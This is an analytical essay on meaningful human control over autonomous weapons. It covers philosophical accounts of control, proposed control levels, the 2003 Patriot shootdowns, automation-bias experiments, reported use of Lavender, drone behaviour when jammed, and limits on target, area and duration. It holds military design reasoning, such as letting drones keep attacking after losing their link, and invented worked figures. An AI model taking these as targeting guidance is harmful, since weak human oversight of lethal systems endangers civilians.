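These lists do not explain why information, understanding and accountability should amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look for the explanation in the philosophy of free will. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The process fails to respond to reasons when, for example, agoraphobia keeps someone indoors even though they see a good reason to go out and help a person in the street. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which soldiers and commanders act, and turn the two parts of the theory into two conditions for control.

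The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One correct result does not show that a system meets this condition. It also matters how the system would behave if the facts were different, an idea borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system should register children at the target if they are there, and not otherwise. If their presence would lead the commander to change the plan, the system's behaviour should change too. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow fails the condition. It gave good results because most of the wolves stood in snow, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

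The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how the condition can fail without any bad intent, because no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits well but assume that using it properly is the commander's job, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon because they lack training.

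A loitering munition like the Harpy could meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition, or the reverse. Suppose a navy sends one over open sea, where it reliably dives on the radars of enemy warships and ignores all others, as the commander wishes. If understanding and responsibility are split between the programmers and the commander in the way just described, the weapon tracks the right reasons, but its actions trace back to nobody, even if every strike is correct. Now suppose an officer who knows the munition cannot detect people sends it over a town, accepts responsibility and hopes that no civilians are near the radars. This meets the tracing condition but not the tracking condition, because the munition would dive on a radar beside a school even though the officer would want it to stop.

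The verdict changes if the officer does not care about the school. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who gains an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. They conclude that both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons and the commander is clearly to blame. Meaningful human control, as they define it, is therefore necessary for morally good use but not sufficient. This is consistent, but it means the same weapon over the same town can pass or fail depending on whose reasons count as relevant, which they treat as a further moral question. Their account is better at exposing gaps in responsibility than at protecting civilians. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) has since tried to resolve an ambiguity in the framework and make it easier for designers to use.

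Neither condition requires a person to approve the attack at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come from decisions made much earlier, but they reject the claim, which they attribute to Roorda, that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough. A procedure can oblige commanders to understand a weapon without ensuring that they do. Before launch, a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could deactivate it at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. The two philosophers recommend better training and suggest changing the surroundings as well as the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars lanes without pedestrians. The nearest equivalent for a weapon is to use it only where it will meet few hard cases.

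### Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules

A navy cannot determine from tracking and tracing whether it needs someone at the console. Amoroso and Tamburrini come closer to an answer in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of these weapons. They argue that no single formula suits every weapon, so they keep the purposes of human control constant and vary its level. The Dutch government's approach, which locates control in the planning of an attack, seems to them too permissive for a weapon that picks targets of opportunity among civilians. They also think a uniform demand for close control would be too strict for a gun that shoots down missiles.

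The human has three roles in their model:

- A person acts as a fail-safe and keeps the weapon's errors from turning into breaches of IHL. Machine-learning systems can make bizarre mistakes that a human operator would easily notice.
- A person bears responsibility. Without clear human control, everyone involved in an unlawful strike can point to a limited role or to the weapon's complexity.
- A person acts as the moral agent, so that no machine takes decisions that affect people's lives, physical integrity or property.

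If-then rules connect these roles to a particular mission. The "if" part describes what the mission is, where the weapon will operate and how it works. The "then" part gives the level of control that the law would require, on a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels. The default is level 1 or 2, at which a person chooses each target, with or without suggestions from software. Lower levels of control become acceptable only through exceptions that states agree internationally and set down as rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose the following guidance for drafting them:

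- Level 3, at which a person approves each attack, may be enough for military objectives that planners have identified and mapped beforehand.
- Level 3 may also be enough for targets of opportunity in structured surroundings, if a person confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are there.
- Level 4, at which a person supervises and can veto, may be enough for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them.
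- An ability to loiter, to make decisions learned from data or to operate in a swarm always counts in favour of level 1 or 2.
- Level 5, at which nobody is involved after activation, is incompatible with meaningful human control.

The treaty they envisage would also oblige states to train users to recognise the weapons' limits. Designers would have to give operators understandable information about how the machine is processing its data and why it is about to take a particular action.

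### The rules applied to a ship's gun and a loitering munition

A ship's anti-missile gun fits the level 4 exception, and Amoroso and Tamburrini name the Phalanx as an example. The rule would be that if a gun defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles, it may fire by itself, but an operator must stay at the console to supervise it and be able to override it. The operator can act as a fail-safe only if there is time to notice a mistake. The role of moral agent raises little difficulty when the target is a missile with nobody on board.

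However, the exception is flawed because it depends on what the weapon defends, not what it attacks, so a gun that fires at crewed aircraft would also qualify. A later version of the model narrows level 4 to purely defensive weapons directed against objects.

The default also creates a practical problem. Until states have agreed on the exception, level 1 or 2 applies even to the ship's gun, so a person would have to pick out each missile, and there is no time to do that. Any treaty based on this model would therefore need to include the exception for missile defence from the day it took effect.

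The Harpy does much worse under these rules because it loiters and attacks targets of opportunity, and because civilians on land may move near a radar at any time. Both facts point to the default, under which a person would have to choose each radar, perhaps from a list that the drone sends back. A Harpy that finds and strikes radars without further human involvement is at level 5, which the rules forbid.

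Over open sea, a commander could argue for level 3 if someone confirmed that no civilian ships were nearby. The drone's loitering weakens that argument, but Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say by how much. Either way, the drone would need a working link to a person where an enemy has the most reason to jam it. States that own such weapons would give up a real military advantage and might prefer to stay outside the treaty.

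The model is stricter here than the other accounts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a highly autonomous future weapon could remain under meaningful human control, given better technology, better institutions and proper limits on its use. Article 36's requirements seem to allow a weapon that finds its own target within a small area and a short time, if the commander can still assess that attack.

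### Three competing phrases

Diplomats do not all use the term "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch recorded in 2018 that most states speak of control and a few of judgement or intervention. Some add an adjective such as "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". The choice of adjective matters less than whether the standard is control or judgement, and whether it applies to individual attacks or to the use of force in general. Article 36 (2014) itself offered "sufficient" and "appropriate" as alternatives to "meaningful". It later preferred "meaningful", partly because that word is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context.

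The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its 2012 directive required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise such judgment. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States explained that the aim was for machines to help carry out what commanders and operators intend. Under this approach, a person does not have to be able to intervene after launch if the weapon reliably does what its user wanted. The United States (2019) also held that IHL already provides a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons, and that the technology could reduce civilian casualties.

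The Geneva drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Because the phrase includes both judgement and control, a commander's careful judgement before launch is not enough unless somebody also exercises control. How much control is needed depends on the context.

None of the phrases comes with a list of permitted weapons, so the results in the table are inferences from each phrase's wording and from what its supporters have written.

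| Practice | Meaningful human control over individual attacks | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves every target the software proposes without examining it | Forbidden | Forbidden, since nobody exercises judgement | Forbidden |
| A ship's gun fires at missiles while an operator watches | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
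| A commander studies an area, then launches a munition that searches it for radars for hours and that nobody can recall | Doubtful, and forbidden if it makes several attacks that need separate assessment | Allowed if it stays within the time, area and targets the commander intended | Unclear, because it depends on the area and on whether limits set before launch count as control |
| One order sends drones to attack any military vehicle in a province for a week | Forbidden, because one decision covers many attacks | Allowed if the commander's judgement is adequate for the whole operation | Unclear, because the phrase does not mention individual attacks |

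The first row weakens the American case against the word "control", which relied on the example of an operator who approves targets by reflex. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude such an operator. The example is a good objection to Britain's 2013 promise of human control, which didn't include that qualifier.

In the last two rows, the American phrase is the most permissive, and it is hard to think of a practice that it forbids but Article 36's phrase allows. The Geneva wording is harder to apply because one government could argue that a timer and a boundary count as control, while another could insist on a working radio link. These readings lead to opposite conclusions about the Harpy.

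### Is the concept too vague to guide design?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that seems to resolve the problem but has no shared meaning. Article 36 replied that every alternative adjective is just as vague until states define the human control they require, and that "meaningful" was only meant to mark this question for negotiation. This is a fair reply to diplomats who prefer "appropriate", but it does not help engineers.

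The later accounts are more useful to a team that wants to build a radar-hunting munition under meaningful human control. The team should use civilian radars and decoys to test whether the software recognises military radars by the right features. It should show an operator why the munition has picked out a particular emitter, and give that operator a link to choose or approve the target. It should also make sure that an identifiable person understands the munition's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

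The team would not learn how many wrong identifications are acceptable, or how free of civilians an area must be to count as structured. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold of reliability, though they say designers may need a reasonable one. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked at what point human control stops being meaningful, and there is still no agreed answer.

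The concept thus guides the choice of features but does not set tolerances. The same is true of proportionality. As Article 36 observes, nobody can explain exactly how much civilian harm outweighs a given military advantage. Commanders apply that rule by judging each case, but engineers need a figure before they can test a product, so states or armed forces would have to supply one for each kind of weapon.

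### Does it require more of machines than of existing weapons?

ICRAC's 2014 minimum standards required a commander to have full awareness of the target area, to be able to perceive and react to any change since the attack was planned, and to have a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that soldiers have fought without full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. If such control has hardly ever existed in war, autonomous weapons are not new in lacking it. They are right about ICRAC's wording, which taken literally would rule out ordinary artillery shells. Their own version requires only enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and does not require the ability to abort.

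This objection applies less to Article 36's version, which accepts some uncertainty about a weapon's effects and treats the ability to intervene as something a long operation may require. The uncertainty also differs in kind, because an archer chooses the target but cannot be sure where the arrow will land, while a Harpy may hit a radar precisely without its user having chosen that radar.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, relates control over a projectile to the time between the human decision and its consequences, and to what might intervene. An arrow flies for seconds and a loitering munition may search for hours, so a single standard can accept the arrow and reject the munition without being biased against machines. Some old weapons fail this standard, above all anti-personnel mines, which can remain active for years. Supporters of meaningful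 human control have to accept that result, as the many states that have banned such mines presumably would.

Devitt also uses the comparison to argue for more autonomy. If a child walks into a building after someone has fired at it, people have traditionally regarded the child's death as terrible but not immoral, because the attacker acted on the best knowledge available. A projectile that could detect the child and abort would prevent the death. Devitt suggests that such timely knowledge is a reason to consider these systems ethically justified, and asks whether there are decisions that humans should not control.

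The argument is convincing for software that can only cancel an attack, because a person has still chosen the target. It is weaker for software that selects a different point to strike, another of Devitt's examples, because no person has judged the new strike. The case for that software depends on the machine's reasoning being robust. Devitt assumes this for the sake of the example, but engineers would have to demonstrate it for a real weapon.

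## How well human supervision holds up in combat

Supervision prevents a wrongful strike only if the supervisor notices the machine's mistake, is willing to overrule it and has time to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework that covers fields such as medicine, measures oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It warns that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Most of the combat evidence comes from highly automated air defences, because armed forces have supervised these weapons for decades.

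### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, counts these as two of only 11 engagements.

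The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for it. The Patriot's computer had misclassified the Tornado as it began its descent. The software's criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The battery sent an electronic identification request and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without alerting the airmen. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and it fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

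The crew had followed its rules of engagement. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew also had little to check the screen against. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft were using. (The inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", but this means that it was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself.)

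After this, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, apparently to get a second look before anything was fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion officer directing the battle ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for a ballistic missile and found the F-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

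People could have prevented both shootdowns. It is unclear whether the crew approved the shot that hit the Tornado or failed to veto it, because Hawley implies that the units were already using automatic mode, while the British inquiry says the crew launched the missile. The second shootdown raises more doubt about human supervision, because commanders had just added a safeguard, and the officer in charge either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight, since the crews had acted as the Army trained them to.

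### Why operators miss errors

In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. According to Armed Forces Journal, he also worried that crews did not take in what their displays showed and trusted the automation without good reason. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel concluded the Patriots had been given too much autonomy and the operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems.

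Hawley explains why having a competent operator is not enough. People are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing unusual happens. Each day without a mistake makes them trust the machine more and makes them less likely to check it. When something goes wrong, they first have to work out what is happening, which takes them longer than it would take someone who had been controlling the system all along. Their skills also fade because the machine does the work that would keep them in practice. So when a rare ambiguous case arises, the operator is out of practice and has seconds to understand it.

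Hawley had described most of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, after Patriot crews first used automatic mode in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army nevertheless went on to use less experienced crews and train them less. Hawley has an interest in showing that his warnings were right, but the British inquiry independently criticised the same training and the instruction to trust the system. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

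Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined failures in which air defences shot down civilian or friendly military aircraft, including three airliners. They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator has little to do until an emergency, and then has to judge within moments whether a machine that processes far more data has made a mistake.

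Bode and Watts argue that operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. They should also be able to abort. The Tornado case fails at least the requirements for situational knowledge and scrutiny, because the crew was cut off from the wider air picture and had learned to trust the system. These cases cannot show how often supervision fails, because Bode and Watts chose incidents that had ended in disaster. Nobody has published a comparable count of the occasions when an operator caught a mistake in time.

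Human judgement can also be the weak point, because a supervisor has to know when to overrule the machine and can get this wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, state that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on its own mistaken judgement.

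### Experiments on automation bias

A person supervising a machine may fail to overrule it when it is wrong, which is a case of automation bias, or reject its output despite evidence that it is reliable, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both in an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

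Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. In the control rounds they received no advice. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right or wrong.

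Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The researchers used a model to estimate how often people switched after AI advice, and found rates of about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Participants also deferred to humans, and followed a well-trained human analyst more often than a well-trained algorithm.

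However, the main measure counts every change of answer, including the times when a participant was wrong and the AI was right, so these percentages are not error rates. The experiment shows who relies on advice, but not how many wrong attacks a supervisor would let through.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets training to be US Army officers at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer from the picture. Across these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age,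 sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

This is encouraging for people who believe in training, and Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the cadets' figure rests on only 20 errors. The cadets may also differ from the public for reasons other than training, and AI became far more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but the Patriot crews had also been told their system was reliable.

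Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of rounds. This figure seems too high. The 702 people in the public sample each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them, which gives about 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it appears to include nearly all of them. Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from people who had already given the AI's answer and had no reason to switch.

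The experiments may understate automation bias in combat, because participants always gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an operator who reviews a machine's proposals sees the machine's answer first. The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. A supervisor who lets a wrong attack run makes something closer to an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raises no alarm. The results are therefore more relevant to weapons that need a person's approval than to weapons that a person can only veto.

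More accurate weapons will not necessarily solve the problem, because their supervisors may catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### The reports about Lavender

Lavender is software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. It recommended targets, but people authorised the strikes and other forces carried them out, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Still, the officers who reviewed its recommendations had much the same task as an operator who approves targets that a weapon proposes.

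The account comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources, according to The Conversation. The list reportedly included up to 37,000 Palestinians, according to Democracy Now! One source quoted by Longreads (2024) said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he or she normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) relayed a reported error rate of 10%, with mistakes such as marking someone who shared a Hamas member's name or had inherited a phone number.

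The Israeli army says that the software's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They say the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The 20-second figure is therefore one anonymous person's description of their own practice and does not establish how the whole army reviewed targets.

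If the description is accurate, the check was poorly suited to catching the errors, because confirming that a target is male would not reveal that he shares a militant's name. The size of the list did not force anyone to hurry either. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, and thirty people could spend ten minutes on each name in the same time. A Patriot crew has about a minute because a missile may be coming, but an army compiling a list of suspects can decide how many reviewers to assign and how long they take. If the later account is right, the main decision was the commanders' choice of an acceptable error rate, and more careful review would have made less difference.

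### How many reviewers a group of drones needs

Time becomes a constraint when one team supervises many weapons. Suppose ten drones each propose a target every 60 seconds, and each review takes one person 20 seconds. That adds up to 200 seconds of review every minute, or enough work for 3.3 full-time reviewers. The unit would have to assign four people, each busy 83% of the time.

Even four reviewers would often fall behind, because proposals do not arrive at regular intervals. If proposals arrive at random and reviews vary in length but average 20 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives a 66% chance that a proposal has to wait. The average wait is about 20 seconds, during which a moving vehicle may have driven onto a crowded street. A fifth reviewer cuts the average wait to about four seconds.

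Commanders may instead be tempted to shorten the reviews. One person responsible for all ten drones would have six seconds per proposal. A two-minute review, which might leave time to look for civilians nearby, would require 20 people, or two per drone. The unit would then need fewer people if one pilot flew each drone. Much of the saving in personnel that autonomy promises therefore depends on brief reviews.

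Small error rates also add up. Ten drones produce 600 proposals an hour. If 5% of these are wrong, reviewers who accept wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets did would approve two or three of the 30 wrong proposals each hour. The cadets were not tired or under fire, and they could verify the answer from a clear set of features.

The numbers in this example are invented, but armed forces are moving in this direction. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that helps to identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The US military has since reportedly used Maven extensively in its war with Iran. *System Literacy*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for air power, explains that such systems now produce detections faster than any person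 can scan the raw sensor feeds, so operators validate what the machine has found instead of finding targets themselves. A reviewer who has not seen the raw feed has less independent knowledge for challenging the machine's findings.

### What a drone does when the link is lost

Human supervision depends on the supervisor being able to communicate with the weapon. A Ukrainian drone attacking a vehicle may lose its radio link before impact, and what it does then depends on how its makers programmed it.

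| Behaviour after the link is lost | Class | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| It aborts the attack by turning back, landing or crashing somewhere safe | Semi-autonomous and in the loop, because it attacks only targets that a person has chosen | The enemy can stop any attack with a jammer |
| It continues against the vehicle the operator approved | Semi-autonomous under the US definition and not autonomous under the ICRC's, although nobody can intervene any longer | It cannot take account of a bus that pulls up beside the vehicle |
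| It searches for a new target and attacks it | Autonomous, out of the loop and at Sharkey's level 5 | No person has judged the new target |

The boundary between continuing toward a marked target and choosing a new one is less clear in flight than in the table, because software that loses the marked vehicle behind trees may pick up a similar one. A design meant only to continue should therefore abort when the software's match to the original object becomes uncertain.

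The age of the approval also matters. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and little will usually change in that time. If it loses the link five kilometres away, the approval will be at least three minutes old when the drone reaches the target. Under the US rule on completing engagements, a drone without a link has to finish within the intended time and area or stop, because it cannot ask an operator for further input. A designer could apply the same logic by letting the drone continue for only a few seconds without a link before it aborts.

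Jamming encourages the second behaviour because it is usually most effective near the target. Radio power in open air falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jamming signal reaches it 400 times as strong as the pilot's. A drone that always aborts when jammed would fail against any vehicle with a good jammer. The Hornet and the TFL-1 module have software that keeps following a marked vehicle so that the drone can continue the attack despite jamming. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control despite jamming but limits range and can snag.

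Ukraine's shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and some as little as 30%. Mykhailo Fedorov said as defence minister that the country needed to remove drone operators from the battlefield. The near-term aim is to let them fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine. This protects the operators, but they still need a link to the drone, and a radio link near the front can still be jammed.

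Ukraine reportedly bans fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, which seems to let a drone continue against an approved target but not choose another. This limit is reasonable, but the camera and processor that follow a marked vehicle can also search for an unmarked one, so a permitted drone and a banned one may differ only by a setting or a software update. That may be why accounts of the Hornet contradict each other.

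### Training, displays and slower attacks

Defenders of supervision can reply that these failures came from poor practice, which armed forces can correct. Since 2003, the Army has started teaching Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, and it has added more oversight to decisions to fire. The West Point results also suggest that trained people can resist bad advice better than the public can.

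But training takes time and experienced people. According to Hawley, as of 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training and still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script. Simulators are of limited help because the situations that most need human judgement are the hardest to simulate. Keeping crews in one job for years would help, but it would leave the Army with fewer people to send elsewhere. Bode and Watts consider stringent training necessary but doubt that it can remove the problem.

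Better displays could help operators see why the software selected a target and how certain it is. UNIDIR (2022) describes the interface as the physical connection between operators and autonomous weapons and says it plays a critical role in human control. A good display might also show the raw image first and reveal the machine's answer only after the operator has given a judgement, as in the two experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while some explanations increase misplaced trust.

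An extra check takes seconds, and live video needs a strong link that the enemy can jam. Displays can also cause mistakes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots, and recommends keeping designs consistent so that a new version doesn't mislead people who learned on an older one. Hawley adds that the Pentagon usually doesn't test a weapon with its users until development is nearly finished, when a redesign is expensive.

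The most direct remedy is to slow the rate at which the drones propose targets. If each of the ten drones proposed a target every five minutes instead of every minute, the same 20-second reviews would need only 0.7 of a reviewer, and two people could spend nearly a minute on each proposal. However, some lawful targets would escape or fire first. After the F-18 was shot down, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this, so the decision effectively removed the Patriot from combat. The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles, so it is unknown how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence.

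How long an armed force can wait before firing depends on the target. An attacker can often wait before striking a parked lorry or a suspected militant, so a commander who refuses to wait is choosing speed over scrutiny. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot wait. An article in War on the Rocks argues that ship defences operating at superhuman speeds sometimes work better without a person in the loop, and Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against large missile salvos for the same reason. For a ship's gun, the more useful human decision is when to switch on the automatic mode, and the crew needs to limit what the gun can fire at before then.

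## Limiting targets, area, duration and number of attacks

Limits set before launch still apply when the operator is tired, slow or cut off by jamming. A munition that can fly for only ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea can do little harm even if nobody is watching it. But people set these limits using what they know before launch, and conditions may change before the weapon strikes.

### Three kinds of control

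Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort the ways of limiting an autonomous weapon by what each one acts on. Their report was a joint project of the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It distinguishes three kinds of control:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its types of target, the area and time in which it operates, and its effects, such as the number and type of munitions it can deliver. They also include fail-safe mechanisms that make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area.
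- Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. Commanders can use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians away with fences, signs and spoken warnings. At sea and in the air, they can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon, veto its choices and switch it off.

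Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from robotics research under which supervision requires one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer overall. Ten drones with one warhead each would therefore need 21 people.

A time limit counts as a control on parameters even if an operator enforces it by switching the weapon off remotely. Jamming can prevent the remote shutdown.

Experts at a 2019 workshop for the project disagreed about why weapons need limits. Some thought that better technology could one day make most of these limits unnecessary. Others held that the law requires people to judge each attack in its context, however capable the machine is. But both groups accepted that users should, at a minimum, apply all three kinds of control.

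Boulanin and colleagues expect almost every use to need a combination of controls, where more of one kind can make up for less of another. For example, if an enemy can jam the link to the operator, limits on targets and fail-safe mechanisms become more important. Boulanin and colleagues allow that a weapon aimed at objects might not need a supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if the other controls give its user "reasonable certainty" about its effects. They do not quantify that certainty.

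### What each limit assumes

Each limit reduces a particular risk, but only if the sensors, maps and place where the weapon operates meet certain conditions.

| Limit | Risk it reduces | Assumptions about sensors and maps | Assumptions about the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | The weapon strikes a kind of object its user did not mean to attack | Sensors can distinguish the target from similar civilian objects and from decoys | Objects of that type remain lawful targets until the strike |
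| Area | The weapon encounters civilian objects that its user has not assessed | Navigation is accurate, and the map shows what is inside the boundary | Few civilians or civilian objects move into the area |
| Duration | The user's assessment becomes outdated | The timer works, and the latest survey of the area is recent | Little changes before the time runs out |
| Number of attacks | The weapon repeats one mistake against many objects | The weapon counts its strikes correctly, and weapons launched together share the count | People can examine the result before they allow another attack |
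| Exclusion of civilians | Civilians are near a target or resemble one | Surveillance detects people who enter despite the warnings | The armed force keeps control of the area, and civilians are able to leave |

A narrower target profile generally matches fewer civilian objects. But legal protection also depends on behaviour and use, so Boulanin and colleagues do not think that technical profiles alone can prevent unlawful strikes.

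Designers can also add a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals. The list covers only places that have been mapped, so it will miss a clinic that opened in a basement last week. If a navigation error puts the drone's estimate of its position off by 300 metres, its boundary and no-strike list will be off by the same distance.

A cap on attacks needs to define what counts as one attack, given Article 36's concern about broad definitions of "attack". The CCW's rules on mines, *Amended Protocol II* (1996), address a similar problem by barring armed forces from treating several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. For an autonomous weapon, the simplest approach is to count each strike as one attack.

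Keeping civilians away is the most direct of these limits, but it can be hard to maintain. Under *Amended Protocol II*, armies that lay long-lasting anti-personnel mines by hand must fence, mark and monitor the area, and clear the mines before they abandon it. If enemy action drives them out, these duties lapse until they regain control, so fences and signs are least reliable when the front line moves. Boulanin and colleagues think these measures were ineffective at protecting civilians from mines, and many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

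### A radar search in numbers

Suppose a commander sends loitering munitions like the Harpy to search four square kilometres for an enemy radar. Each square kilometre contains 50 civilian objects that the software must distinguish from military radars, and it wrongly matches 1% of them to the target profile. With 200 such objects in the search area, the commander should expect two wrongful matches. If the search covers only half a square kilometre, it includes 25 objects and the expected number falls to 0.25, or one wrongful match in every four searches on average. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the limits interact.

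| Result | 4 km² | 0.5 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful matches | 2 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one wrongful match | 87% | 22% |
| Expected wrongful strikes with a cap of one attack, if no enemy radar is present | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Chance that a single attack hits the wrong object, if one enemy radar is present | 57% | 12% |

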